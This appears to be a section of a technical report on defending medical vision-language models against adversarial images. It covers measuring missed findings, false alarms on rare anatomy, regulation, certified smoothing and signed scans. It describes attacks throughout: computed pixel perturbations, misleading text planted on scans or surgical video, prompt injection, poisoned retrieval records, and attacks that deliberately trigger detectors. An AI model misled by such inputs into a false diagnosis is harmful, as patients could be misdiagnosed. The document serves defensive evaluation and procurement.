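Generative models can also add false signs of disease to an image. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, warned that this could happen when a model's training data contain too many or too few sick patients. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, showed examples in which AI denoising created false lesions on PET scans and false blood-flow patterns on SPECT, another kind of nuclear scan. The examples do not measure how often this happens, and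 neither paper tested a defence against attacks.

### Measuring lost findings

The most useful test is to run clean images with confirmed findings through the model with and without the defence, then to report sensitivity for each finding and lesion size range and count the findings that appear only with the defence.

Overall accuracy is not enough to measure how a defence affects the detection of small findings. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a small nodule. The model finds 40 of the nodules without the defence and 25 with it. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but sensitivity for small nodules falls from 80% to 50%.

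A CT study of liver lesions is a good model for reporting results by lesion size. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 patients at three radiation doses. Radiologists detected 90% of lesions over 10 mm at the standard dose and 87% at the lowest dose with deep-learning denoising. For smaller lesions, detection fell from 79% to 45%.

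The lower dose caused this loss, not the denoising. At the same dose, radiologists found about as many lesions with deep-learning denoising as with the older method, although the deep-learning images had 40% less noise. Results differ by task, however. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, similar processing improved the detection of 1 cm lesions in artificial test bodies, but the study did not settle its effect on smaller ones.

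Image-similarity scores are a poor substitute for counting findings. A common one, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is higher when the processed image is closer to the original. In the wrist study, slightly blurred images had a higher PSNR than images compressed at strength 30 (42.7 versus 40.8), but the classifier was right on fewer of them (84% versus 89%).

PSNR can still reveal a purifier that changes images heavily. *DBLP* (2025) reports a PSNR of 24.1 for DiffPure on non-medical images, or a typical change of about 16 brightness levels per pixel. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) points out that developers often overlook such changes because they tune purifiers for classification accuracy.

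The test also needs enough lesions. With 100 small nodules and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Njølstad and colleagues calculated that they needed 235 lesions to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, assuming that radiologists would detect 95% at the standard dose. A test that finds no significant loss may be too small to detect one. The European Society of Radiology recommends deciding in advance how large a loss would matter and choosing the sample size accordingly. It also warns that a negligible average loss can hide failures to detect difficult findings, especially among less expert readers.

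Testers should use the same settings here as in the attack test. Otherwise a vendor could report robustness with heavy purification and diagnostic accuracy with light purification. For a randomised purifier, testers should process each image several times and report how often a finding disappears. A radiologist should also compare the original and processed images to determine whether the defence removed the finding or the VLM failed to report a finding that was still visible.

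A hospital could insert invented lesions into images to test whether reviewers would notice them. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a diffusion method for adding false details of a chosen type, severity and location to medical and other images.

### Rare anatomy, implants and noisy images

A detector designed to detect unusual images may also flag scans of patients with unusual anatomy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the bottom. Among 100,000 people having abdominal scans, that would be about 200 patients, or 20 times the number of altered images in the earlier example.

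The 200 images in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) would suit a false-alarm test. Half show rare anatomy and half show typical anatomy, and they come from seven kinds of imaging. Across 25 VLMs, average accuracy on simple questions was 71% for typical anatomy and 28% for rare anatomy. When the question was about joined kidneys, 96% of the models' answers described two separate ones.

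Such errors could set off MirrorCheck, because an image redrawn from a caption that describes two normal kidneys may differ too much from the untampered original. Mayer and colleagues did not run any attack detector on their images, and no one else seems to have published results from doing so. Their set is large enough to reveal a large problem but too small to confirm a low false-alarm rate, since a detector that raised no alerts on the 100 unusual images could still have a true rate of about 3%.

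Scanner faults and ordinary noise may be a bigger source of false alarms. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for spotting unfamiliar images, reports that Mahalanobis distance tends to respond well to changes in how an image was made and poorly to new kinds of content. An old scanner may therefore be more likely than a rare disease to trigger a detector based on this measure. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), 18 of 23 images with MRI artefacts were more than one standard deviation from the training average. A hospital would use a much looser limit for alerts, so this is not a false-alarm rate.

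False alarms on images with pacemakers and other implants need to be measured separately. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, released hand-checked labels for images with pacemakers, which testers could use to compare false-alarm rates with and without the device. They also found that the best network layer for spotting an artefact depends on the artefact, so a detector that combines many layers to catch more attacks may also flag more implants and scanner faults.

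Noise has received more attention outside medicine. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, recommended testing defences on naturally degraded images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports such a test on small photographs with added random noise, where a detector was 96.4% accurate. If the test used equal numbers of noisy and attacked images, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

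In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026) introduced MediMeta-C, a collection of artificially degraded scans, and tested five medical VLMs on it and the similar MedMNIST-C. The models did much worse on degraded images. The paper reports no results for an attack detector, so the false-alarm rate on these images is unknown.

An alert on a badly degraded scan may still be useful if the VLM would have misread it. Testers should therefore count flagged images that the model reads correctly separately from those it misreads. They should also keep awkward cases in the test set. Lin and colleagues excluded 28 of their 668 test X-rays, including 12 with anatomical changes from arthritis and one with a hardware artefact. That may be reasonable when studying image quality, but a false-alarm test needs to include such images.

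### After a rejection

When a detector rejects a scan, staff should first fetch another copy from the scanner, if it still has one, and compare the two files. The comparison shows much more clearly than the detector's score whether the image was altered after it left the scanner. If the files match, the alert was probably false. If they differ, staff should keep both as evidence and use the scanner's copy. Repeating the scan is a last resort because another X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and the patient may have left.

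While a flagged file is being checked, a radiologist can read the scan without an AI draft. In the hospital network described by Huang and colleagues, documentation took 29 seconds longer on average without AI. Across 10,000 false alerts, this adds about 80 hours to the time spent checking the files.

Radiologists should not have to judge by eye whether someone has tampered with an image. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists recognised only 45% of wholly AI-generated X-rays and mistook 7.6% of real ones for synthetic. Small perturbations would probably be even harder to spot.

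A second AI model could provide a fallback draft for scans the detector rejects, but the attack might also work on that model. An attacker who knows that rejected scans go to a weaker model could trigger the detector on purpose. Any fallback draft should therefore carry a warning, and the hospital should include the fallback model in its adaptive test.

The American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. The college encourages manufacturers to show when an AI product has rejected an image and why. It also advises practices to decide who may take a product offline and to train staff to work without AI during outages.

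Nobody seems to have published measurements of the delay that rejections add in emergency or intraoperative use. If checking a rejected file takes five minutes and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the average delay is 30 seconds, but one patient in ten waits the full five minutes, which could matter for someone with a suspected stroke. In an emergency, the defence should hold back only the AI output and let the scan reach the radiologist immediately. If the hospital uses AI to decide which scans to read first, rejected scans should go near the top of the list so that urgent findings don't wait in the ordinary queue.

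Surgical video leaves no time to check files. At 25 frames a second, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would raise about 90 false alarms an hour, probably in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. A purifier that takes about a second per image could not keep up. The surgical team cannot record the same moment again, so the display should show clearly that AI support is unavailable. Leaving the last reading on screen could mislead the surgeon if bleeding had started since.

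### Attacks meant to trigger the detector

An attacker who wants to disrupt care can try to get images rejected. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested this idea on non-medical text classifiers protected by detectors. The attack changed texts so that the detector raised an alarm while the classifier still gave the right answer. Average detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset. The attacker needed only the labels and confidence scores from the classifier and the detector.

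Provoking rejections may be even easier with medical images. The attacker only needs to push the detector's score over its threshold, without having to fool the VLM. Yao and colleagues' stress test showed that tiny pixel changes can greatly alter the features that many detectors rely on. Harmless writing on a scan might also trigger a strict content screen. None of the medical studies described here measured how easily an attacker could provoke rejections.

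*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes that many false positives can strain a system and make it less available. *APHRODITE*, a paper on network intrusion detection, warns that attackers can use false alarms to overwhelm IT staff or hide a real attack. If each alert took five minutes to review, 120 altered scans would occupy one person for ten hours. If the hospital then switched the detector off, the attacker could send the images meant to cause a misdiagnosis.

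Rusert reduced the problem with a simple check of the classifier's confidence, which restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. But a report-writing VLM may not provide a usable confidence score.

Rusert treats alerts about altered inputs as detector errors if the classifier was still right. In a hospital, these alerts would be correct warnings that someone had changed a file, even if the change did not affect the diagnosis. Hospitals can often check a suspicious scan against the scanner's copy, an option that a website checking users' posts lacks. Automating this comparison would keep the checking time short and give staff a reason to investigate the network instead of turning off the detector.

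A vendor's test should therefore include an attacker who tries only to get scans rejected. The vendor should report the smallest change that triggers the detector, and the hospital should rehearse a day on which hundreds of scans arrive without AI drafts.

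## Defences in clinical use and what regulators require

Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Some manufacturers may do so anyway, but their security test reports usually go to the regulator, not the public, so a hospital will probably have to ask for them.

### What is known about products in use

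Ghosh and colleagues give no source for their claim that clinical VLMs commonly have input-level defences. The filters they tried, such as JPEG compression and ComDefend, are common in research papers, but that doesn't show that hospitals use them. Ghosh and colleagues may have meant routine preprocessing. The 12-hospital reporting system described in the first section, for example, crops every X-ray and fits it into a fixed square, but presumably to suit the model rather than to stop attackers. None of the studies described here tested a defence inside a clinical product.

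Few VLM products in the United States have got far enough for FDA to review such a defence. In the second half of 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the category that includes report-writing VLMs. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, describes a possible exception, an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025 and that uses a language model to talk to patients. A fixed protocol runs underneath the conversation, which may be why the government doesn't count the product as generative.

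Products closer to a medical VLM are approaching the market. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the clearance of a tool built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to specific tasks. The tool locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, so the tests on medical image classifiers in earlier sections are probably a better guide to its weaknesses than those on report-writing models. FDA has also granted "breakthrough" status to software that drafts radiology reports, including Aidoc's First Read (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026) and a Harrison.ai product (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That status speeds up a product's path through FDA but does not authorise its sale.

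Hospitals can also acquire generative AI that FDA has never reviewed. A lawyer at Honigman told MedTech Dive that many companies are focusing on administrative tools that fall outside the device rules. An FDA pilot programme called TEMPO also lets some companies collect real-world data without the usual authorisation before sale. Buyers should therefore check whether FDA has reviewed a product before relying on that review for security.

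### Products built on general models

Many clinical tools send their images to a general-purpose model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These models have their own safeguards, which may not address attacks on medical images. Zhang and colleagues tested four general models on surgical videos and found no robust guardrails against prompt injection in any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the text on a video looked inconsistent, which would help a surgeon only if it happened reliably. Qwen 2.5-VL withheld 7% of its answers because of what the videos showed, but it did so on unaltered clips as well as attacked ones, and a false caption could still mislead it when it did answer.

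A supplier may cite the model developer's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. A prompt-injection result in the card is useful to a hospital only if the testers adapted their attacks to the safeguards and the card states how many attempts they made. Tests on web pages or emails are also weak evidence of how the model handles false findings written on a scan, because a false finding need not contain any instruction.

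Even a good system-card result would describe only one part of the clinical product, because the supplier adds its own prompt, image processing and perhaps a database of past reports. Each of these can introduce a weakness or remove one. FDA takes a similar view of evaluation in general. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the device manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it.

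The manufacturer may know little about the foundation model in its device. FDA has suggested that foundation-model developers could file confidential information with it, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's guardrails and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such details.

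### FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The main US document is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which the agency finalised in February. It is guidance, so manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. That law, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, applies to "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet. It requires their makers to have processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, but does not specify which attacks they should test.

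FDA recommends several kinds of security test. The table applies four of them to an image filter in front of a VLM.

| Test | What it could show about the filter | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or unexpected data | Whether a damaged file crashes the filter or gets past it | A valid image with a computed perturbation |
| Scanning for known vulnerabilities | Whether the filter's software has published security flaws | Errors in how the VLM reads an image |
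| Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in | Whether an outsider can reach the filter or switch it off | Perturbations and planted text, unless the testers agreed to try them |
| Threat-mitigation testing | Whether the filter stops the attacks that the manufacturer listed | Attacks that the manufacturer did not list |

Fuzz testing is a particularly poor substitute for an adversarial attack because random changes to an image are much weaker than changes computed to cause an error. A filter could therefore pass millions of random tests and still fail on one image altered by a computed attack.

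Threat-mitigation testing comes closest to an adaptive test. FDA recommends that manufacturers show that each security control works against the threats they have identified. A manufacturer that lists "an attacker who knows our filter" as a threat would need evidence that the filter stops that attacker. But FDA's testing guidance does not mention adaptive attacks on AI models, so a manufacturer could list only ready-made attacks and still follow it.

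Some of FDA's other recommendations would make an adaptive test more credible. A penetration-test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the results. If an outside company ran the test, the manufacturer should give FDA the company's original report. FDA also recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

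Manufacturers should also explain how their systems would respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. This matters for a VLM on a central server, because an attacker who finds a way past a shared filter could use the same method against every hospital the server supports.

### The draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals more directly with attacks on AI models, but that guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency planned to finalise it during the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

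In the draft, FDA lists "model evasion" as a risk, in which an attacker crafts or modifies inputs to deceive a model. It also lists data poisoning, which could include false records in a RAG database. FDA says manufacturers should explain why their security tests suit these risks and should run at least fuzz and penetration tests, but it does not list adaptive testing.

To counter evasion, the FDA suggests retraining the model on attacked images and strictly checking that inputs match expected patterns. Input checks are in effect an external defence, and they need testing against attackers who know of them, because an attacker can make altered images look typical, as Yao and colleagues did. The FDA asks manufacturers to report how retraining affects accuracy but not how input checks do, even though these checks can reject or distort clean scans.

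Under the draft, FDA would still learn a lot about a filter built into a manufacturer's product. Manufacturers should describe any preprocessing and any software that checks input quality, including software from other companies, and explain how they chose their thresholds. They should also account for differences between the version they tested and the version they sell.

If a hospital adds its own filter, the manufacturer's published accuracy figures may not apply, because they were measured on images that had not gone through that filter. Before installing it, the hospital should ask the manufacturer whether it supports the change, then repeat the accuracy tests on clean images with the filter in place.

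FDA reviewers seem to be asking more about AI security even though the guidance isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a sharp rise in such questions, including for products whose only connection is a USB port. The law firm's examples concern data control, poisoning and access to personal data, so they do not show that reviewers ask for image filters to be tested against attacks. The firm also says that FDA has recognised an industry report, AAMI CR515:2025, which lists 15 types of threat to medical machine learning, including inputs crafted to cause errors.

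### Proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper shows what the FDA might ask for later, but it is neither draft nor final guidance and creates no new expectations for manufacturers.

One of its ten proposed groups of benchmark tests would examine whether a device stays within its intended role under adversarial prompting and prompt injection. Innolitics reports that a device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. A shared benchmark would make products easier to compare, but developers could tune their filters to a fixed set of attacks, and the scores would then be weak evidence of how well a device resists new ones.

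FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics supports the idea, arguing that studies before sale test only one version of a model and that monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. This argument is reasonable when performance changes gradually, for example because of new scanners or different patients. It is less convincing for deliberate attacks, which may be rare and hard to recognise.

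Suppose, as in the previous section, that an attacker alters 10 of a department's 100,000 images in a year. If clinicians review a random 1% of cases, they have about a 10% chance of seeing an altered image. They would also have to recognise the tampering, and the errors it causes look much like ordinary AI errors. An adaptive test before sale can find the weakness without exposing patients to it.

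Updates are also a problem, because the developer of a general model can change it without involving the device manufacturer. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. That would be a useful check on ordinary accuracy, but replaying old attack images would be less informative because an attacker fitted them to the old model. The new version might resist all of them and still fail against a new attack.

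Manufacturers can agree some changes with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan would be a natural place to commit to a new adaptive test whenever the model or its defence changes.

### The EU AI Act and the NIST taxonomy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit than the US law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not prescribe a test, so a manufacturer could claim to comply without testing its defences against attackers who know of them. An assessor could still reasonably ask how the manufacturer knows that the defences work without such a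 test.

The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk requirements would apply to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should check which date is in force and ask suppliers which one they are working to.

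The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In it, NIST warns that stronger attacks have defeated many proposed defences. Manufacturers are not required to follow the taxonomy, but a hospital can use its terms in a contract to specify the kind of attacker it is concerned about.

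### What to ask a supplier

1. Which attackers did you test against? The supplier should state each attacker's goal, point of access, perturbation budget, number of tries and knowledge of the defence. It should report altered pixels, planted text and poisoned records separately.

2. What happened when the testers knew about the defence and tried to beat it? Ask for the original report, including who ran the test, how long they spent and how often they succeeded for each finding. If the supplier has tested only ready-made attacks, the hospital should assume that an informed attacker would do better.

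3. How does the defence affect clean images? The answer should include sensitivity with and without the defence for each important finding and lesion size, and the false-alarm rate per examination. The settings should be the same as in the attack test.

4. What would make you test again? A new model version, filter or detection threshold should all lead to a new adaptive test. If another company supplies the model, the contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the hospital stay on the tested version until the new results are ready.

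5. What does the system record? Useful logs include the original file, the processed image, the detector's score, the versions of the model and defence, and the draft report. Without both images, staff can't tell whether an attacker hid a finding or the filter erased it. The logs also contain patient data, so the supplier should say who can read them and how long it keeps them.

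## Certified smoothing, robust encoders and verified image sources

The best evidence a supplier can usually offer for a filter, purifier or detector is a list of attacks that failed against it. Other defences give different assurances. Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical proof, training on attacked images makes the model itself harder to fool, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a file.

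| Protection | What it assures against an attacker who knows about it | Can a hospital add it to a closed commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, purifier or detector | Nothing beyond the attacks that testers tried | Usually |
| Randomised smoothing | The majority answer stays the same if the total pixel change is below a stated size | Yes, at the price of many queries per image |
| Training on attacked images | Nothing proven, though testers can attack the model directly | No |
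| Digital signature | Nobody without the signing key changed the signed data | Yes |

### A proof from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, sends them all to the model and returns the most common answer. The procedure resembles the majority vote over purified copies, but it has a theorem behind it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value and the leading answer has a probability of at least p. Then no change to the image smaller than

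R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. R, the certified radius, limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof works because noisy copies of the original image and of a slightly altered one overlap heavily, so the model receives almost the same mixture of inputs. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the leading answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a change of 0.1 leaves that probability at 81% or more. A change of 0.32 could lower it to 50%, so R is about 0.32. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the theorem.

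That radius is much smaller than the usual perturbation budgets. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 of the brightness range moves the image an L2 distance of about 12.2, or 38 times the radius of 0.32. Spread evenly over the image, the radius allows a change of about a fifth of one brightness level per value. If each altered value changes by the full 8/255, the radius covers only about 35 pixels, roughly a 6 × 6 patch. Certifying a distance of 12.2 at p = 0.9 would take noise with a standard deviation of 9.5 times the whole brightness range, which would make the scan unreadable.

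Taking more votes increases the certified radius only slowly, because p must be a lower bound calculated from the votes, with a small allowed chance of error. If that chance is 0.1%, a unanimous vote over 100 copies certifies a radius of 1.5σ, and a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies certifies 3.2σ.

The theorem also doesn't show that the answer is right. A model that calls every scan normal would get the largest radius the votes allow. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed model reads correctly with a radius of at least a given size. Images outside that share may still resist attack, but there is no proof that they do.

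Planted text falls well outside these radii. Black writing that covers 500 white pixels is a change of about 39.

### Certified results for medical models

Ordinary medical VLMs classify noisy images poorly, which keeps p low and the radius small. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) addresses this without changing the model's weights. It is designed for CLIP-style medical VLMs, which classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each diagnosis. PromptSmooth replaces the fixed wording of these texts with learned numerical prompts that suit noisy images. The few-shot version learns its prompts beforehand from 16 labelled images per class. The full version also adjusts them for each incoming image, so that the model classifies noisy copies of the image confidently and consistently.

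The table shows certified accuracy on bowel tissue slides in nine classes, with clean accuracy at the same noise level in brackets. Diffusion smoothing, the older method shown for comparison, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before it goes to the VLM.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion smoothing | 57% (58%) | 49% (53%) | 41% (53%) | 26% (53%) | 16% (53%) |
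| Few-shot PromptSmooth | 78% (81%) | 68% (81%) | 52% (76%) | 26% (50%) | 18% (50%) |
| Full PromptSmooth | 82% (82%) | 81% (82%) | 75% (77%) | 48% (54%) | 46% (54%) |

To change every pixel value by 1/255, the smallest commonly used attack budget, an attacker needs a radius of almost exactly 1.5. Even the full version certified fewer than half of the slides at that radius, and the noise it required cut clean accuracy from 82% to 54%.

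The full version's figures may also overstate what has been proved. Hussein and colleagues state the theorem for a fixed classifier, but this version tunes its prompts on the image it receives. An attacker who changes the image also changes the prompts, so the votes on the clean image come from a slightly different classifier than the votes on the altered one. The few-shot version keeps its prompts fixed and avoids this problem, so its row is more reliable.

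Results on chest X-rays were weaker. On a two-class COVID task, where guessing would get about half the images right, the full version certified 69% of images at a radius of 0.1 and 53% at 0.5. On a three-class pneumonia task, where guessing would get about a third right, it certified 41% and 33% at the same radii.

*Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025), a follow-up, adapts the image side as well, because tuning text alone struggled under heavy noise. One variant learns visual and text prompts together from a few examples. The other adds small trainable matrices to the image encoder and adjusts them for each test image. The abstract reports significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods but gives no radii or percentages. The second variant again raises the question of whether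 the certificate holds, since smoothing assumes a fixed classifier.

Smoothing can be an external defence that comes with guarantees. A wrapper that adds noise, removes it with a diffusion model and counts the answers needs only the VLM's outputs, but it takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, diffusion smoothing took 4 minutes 40 seconds per image on one graphics processor. PromptSmooth took 1.9 seconds after 40 seconds of tuning, but the tuning needs gradients from the VLM's text encoder, which a closed model does not provide.

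### Smoothing a written report

The theorem needs a count of identical answers, so differently worded reports are a problem here too. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by having a second language model group answers that mean the same thing. If there are only two possible meanings and the second model is wrong at a rate e, the true share p follows from the counted share q:

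p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.94. These errors make the majority look smaller than it is, so using q itself is the cautious choice. However, the proof assumes that the second model errs equally often in both directions. If it tended to misclassify "small pneumothorax" as "no pneumothorax", it would inflate the count for the normal answer and invalidate the radius.

The experiments used the general-purpose LLaVA 1.6 and images altered to make it comply with harmful requests. Using 100 noisy copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 copies gave, and took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors. Using 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds. For radiology, it would probably be best to certify one finding at a time by checking whether each report mentions it, since two reports can agree on a collapsed lung and differ on everything else.

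Another approach is to certify the encoder. *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) smooths the image features and proves a minimum similarity between the features of the clean and attacked images. Similar features make similar reports more likely but don't guarantee them, because a small difference could still change the language model's diagnosis. Jain and colleagues conclude that certificates suit single perception components best, and that certifying a whole multimodal model, including how it follows instructions, remains difficult.

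### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, engineers generate attacked images and train the model to answer them correctly. The method does not guarantee protection against attacks that nobody tried, but it adds no separate filter that could hide the gradient, so testers can attack the finished model directly. Both of the defences that held up in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues used adversarial training.

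Early work on medical VLMs addressed a related problem, pre-training data that already contain attacked images and captions. In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on radiology data with up to 30% of the pairs altered. Altering 5% or 10% sometimes improved later performance, perhaps because it made the model less likely to memorise details, but larger shares harmed it. Their remedy trains a small network on top of the frozen features, which suits a hospital that cannot retrain the whole model. It mainly repairs the effects of contaminated training data, though one part also pushes the classes further apart to resist attacks.

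In *DGHFA* (2025), Xiao, Wu and colleagues used a large medical VLM as the teacher for a much smaller image encoder and included attacked images in the training. On pathology slides, the small model scored 95.8% on clean images and 86.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the fine-tuned teacher scored 97.3% and 63.6%. On chest X-rays, the small model scored 85.4% and 68.4%, and the teacher 89.5% and 54.5%. The protection therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on slides and 4.1 points on X-rays.

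The unprotected teacher still classified 64% of slides correctly under attack, which is suspiciously high. Ma and colleagues had cut the accuracy of unprotected medical classifiers to below 1% with an eighth of the attack budget. The attack on the teacher was probably flawed, in which case the small model's 86% is also too high.

The same doubt applies to the most striking result for a medical VLM that answers questions. For *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on attacked images from eight kinds of imaging, using reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 84%, against 25% for a version trained only on clean images, while clean accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. But the attack lowered the accuracy of the unmodified MedGemma only from 69% to 54%, a small drop for an attacker with full access. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge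 that they tested no other family of attacks and none aimed at the model's reasoning. They describe randomised smoothing as a second layer but report no certified accuracy, citing the computation required.

### Why the encoder has to come first

The strongest evidence about encoders comes from non-medical images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared two ways to give LLaVA a robust image encoder. The plug-and-play approach, used for FARE and Sim-CLIP, is to tune CLIP on attacked images while keeping its features close to the original ones, so that it fits into an existing VLM. The other approach is to train an encoder on attacked image-text pairs at web scale, then train the rest of the VLM to work with it.

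The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about everyday images. The stronger attack at 8/255 tries pushing the model away from each of several correct answers, then concentrates on the images where this has not worked.

| Image encoder | Clean | Standard attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP (plug-and-play) | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
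| FARE (plug-and-play) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the VLM also trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The large-scale encoder did better than the plug-and-play ones on both clean and attacked images. It also lost less fine detail. On questions that require reading text in a photograph, accuracy on clean images was 43% with ordinary CLIP, 39% with the large-scale encoder and 31% with FARE. Even so, the best model in the table answered fewer than a third of questions correctly under the stronger attack.

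Adversarial training on top of ordinary CLIP reduced clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that the language side cannot learn to be robust while the features it receives are fragile. SafeMed-R1 started from an ordinary VLM, so this finding is another reason to test it harder. The models and tasks differ, so the finding doesn't directly contradict SafeMed-R1's results.

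No medical encoder seems to have had adversarial pre-training on that scale. A hospital could ask a supplier whether its encoder began as a robust one, but could not make the change itself. The hospital would also need to remeasure sensitivity for each important finding.

### Checking where the image came from

A digital signature can reveal any change to an image file, whatever the change looks like. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file and encrypts it with a private key that never leaves the machine. Anyone with the matching public key can check the fingerprint against the file. Changing one pixel by one brightness level (1/255) changes the fingerprint, so the check fails for a perturbation that small as well as for an added tumour. The defence still works if the attacker knows the whole scheme, because only the private key is secret and the hospital can replace it.

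DICOM files can carry digital signatures, and the signer chooses which parts of the file to cover. Correcting a misspelled patient name invalidates a signature that covers the name, but if the signature leaves the name out, an attacker can attach one patient's genuine scan to another patient. Lossy compression and resizing also invalidate a signature over the pixels, so the server has to verify the signature before any such processing.

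An encrypted connection on which both machines prove their identity would have blocked the interception that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated between a CT scanner and the archive. This connection protects the file only in transit, whereas a signature stays with the file in storage. Access control limits who can write to the archive or to a retrieval database. It can also limit how often someone queries the model, which hampers attacks that rely on repeated queries.

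| Attacker | Does checking the scanner's signature stop them? |
|---|---|
| Someone who alters scans on the network | Yes |
| An intruder who edits scans in the archive | Yes, if the model's server checks each file as it arrives |
| An intruder who substitutes another patient's signed scan | Only if the signature covers identity and date, and the server compares them with the order |
| A patient who uploads altered scans | Only if the original hospital signed them and the portal refuses unsigned files |
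| An insider who controls the scanner or its key | No |
| Someone who places misleading writing in view of the camera | No, because the camera signs a genuine picture of it |
| A staff member who adds a false report to a retrieval database | No, though a signed entry shows whose account added it |

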